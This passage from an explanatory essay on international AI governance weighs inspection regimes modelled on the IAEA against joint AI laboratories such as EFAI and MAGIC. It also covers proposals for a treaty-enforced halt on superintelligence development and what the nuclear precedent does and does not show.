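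Giving more countries a veto would reduce this danger but slow decisions. Several well-regulated companies would spread power more widely, and Forethought worries that a joint project might be worse in this respect. A voter who feared dictatorship more than an accident could reasonably prefer the companies, even if a joint project would spend more on safety.

### Inspectors before a joint laboratory

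*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments should first ban the most dangerous kinds of AI development by treaty, then set up inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. On this view, safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research. A new European lab is politically realistic but would do little for safety, while a merger of all the leading labs might help a great deal but is unlikely to happen.

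This is a good objection to a project like EFAI, which can't make anyone else slow down. It is weaker against a monopoly such as MAGIC, which includes enforcement. But a monopoly would need inspectors to detect training outside the project, so governments would have to build much of the inspection system anyway. They could do that without first deciding who should own the labs.

The nuclear precedent doesn't fully support the essay's preference for a treaty first and an institution second. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gave it broader inspection duties once the treaty existed. The agency also can't stop a determined state from building a bomb by itself. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

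Some plans combine inspection with joint development. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes an agency that would let countries accumulate large numbers of chips only if they accepted verifiable safety rules. Frontier training would happen at one international facility, and the agency would supervise access to the finished models. The agency would thus be separate from the builders, whereas CERN had no such separate body when it reviewed its collider.

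Other proposals would have inspectors enforce a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping dangerous advances until developers can proceed without catastrophic risk, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. A halt would give safety researchers more time than any project that kept building AI. But every government would have to give up the benefits of more capable AI for an unknown period, and would need to trust the inspectors completely before agreeing.

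Inspection alone would not fund the unprofitable experiments that Hammond describes or create a developer whose main job was safety. But it would cost far less than an AGI project, and governments could start by counting advanced chips and visiting large data centres while the labs stayed in private hands. If inspectors found no cheating, a later joint project could proceed without rushing.
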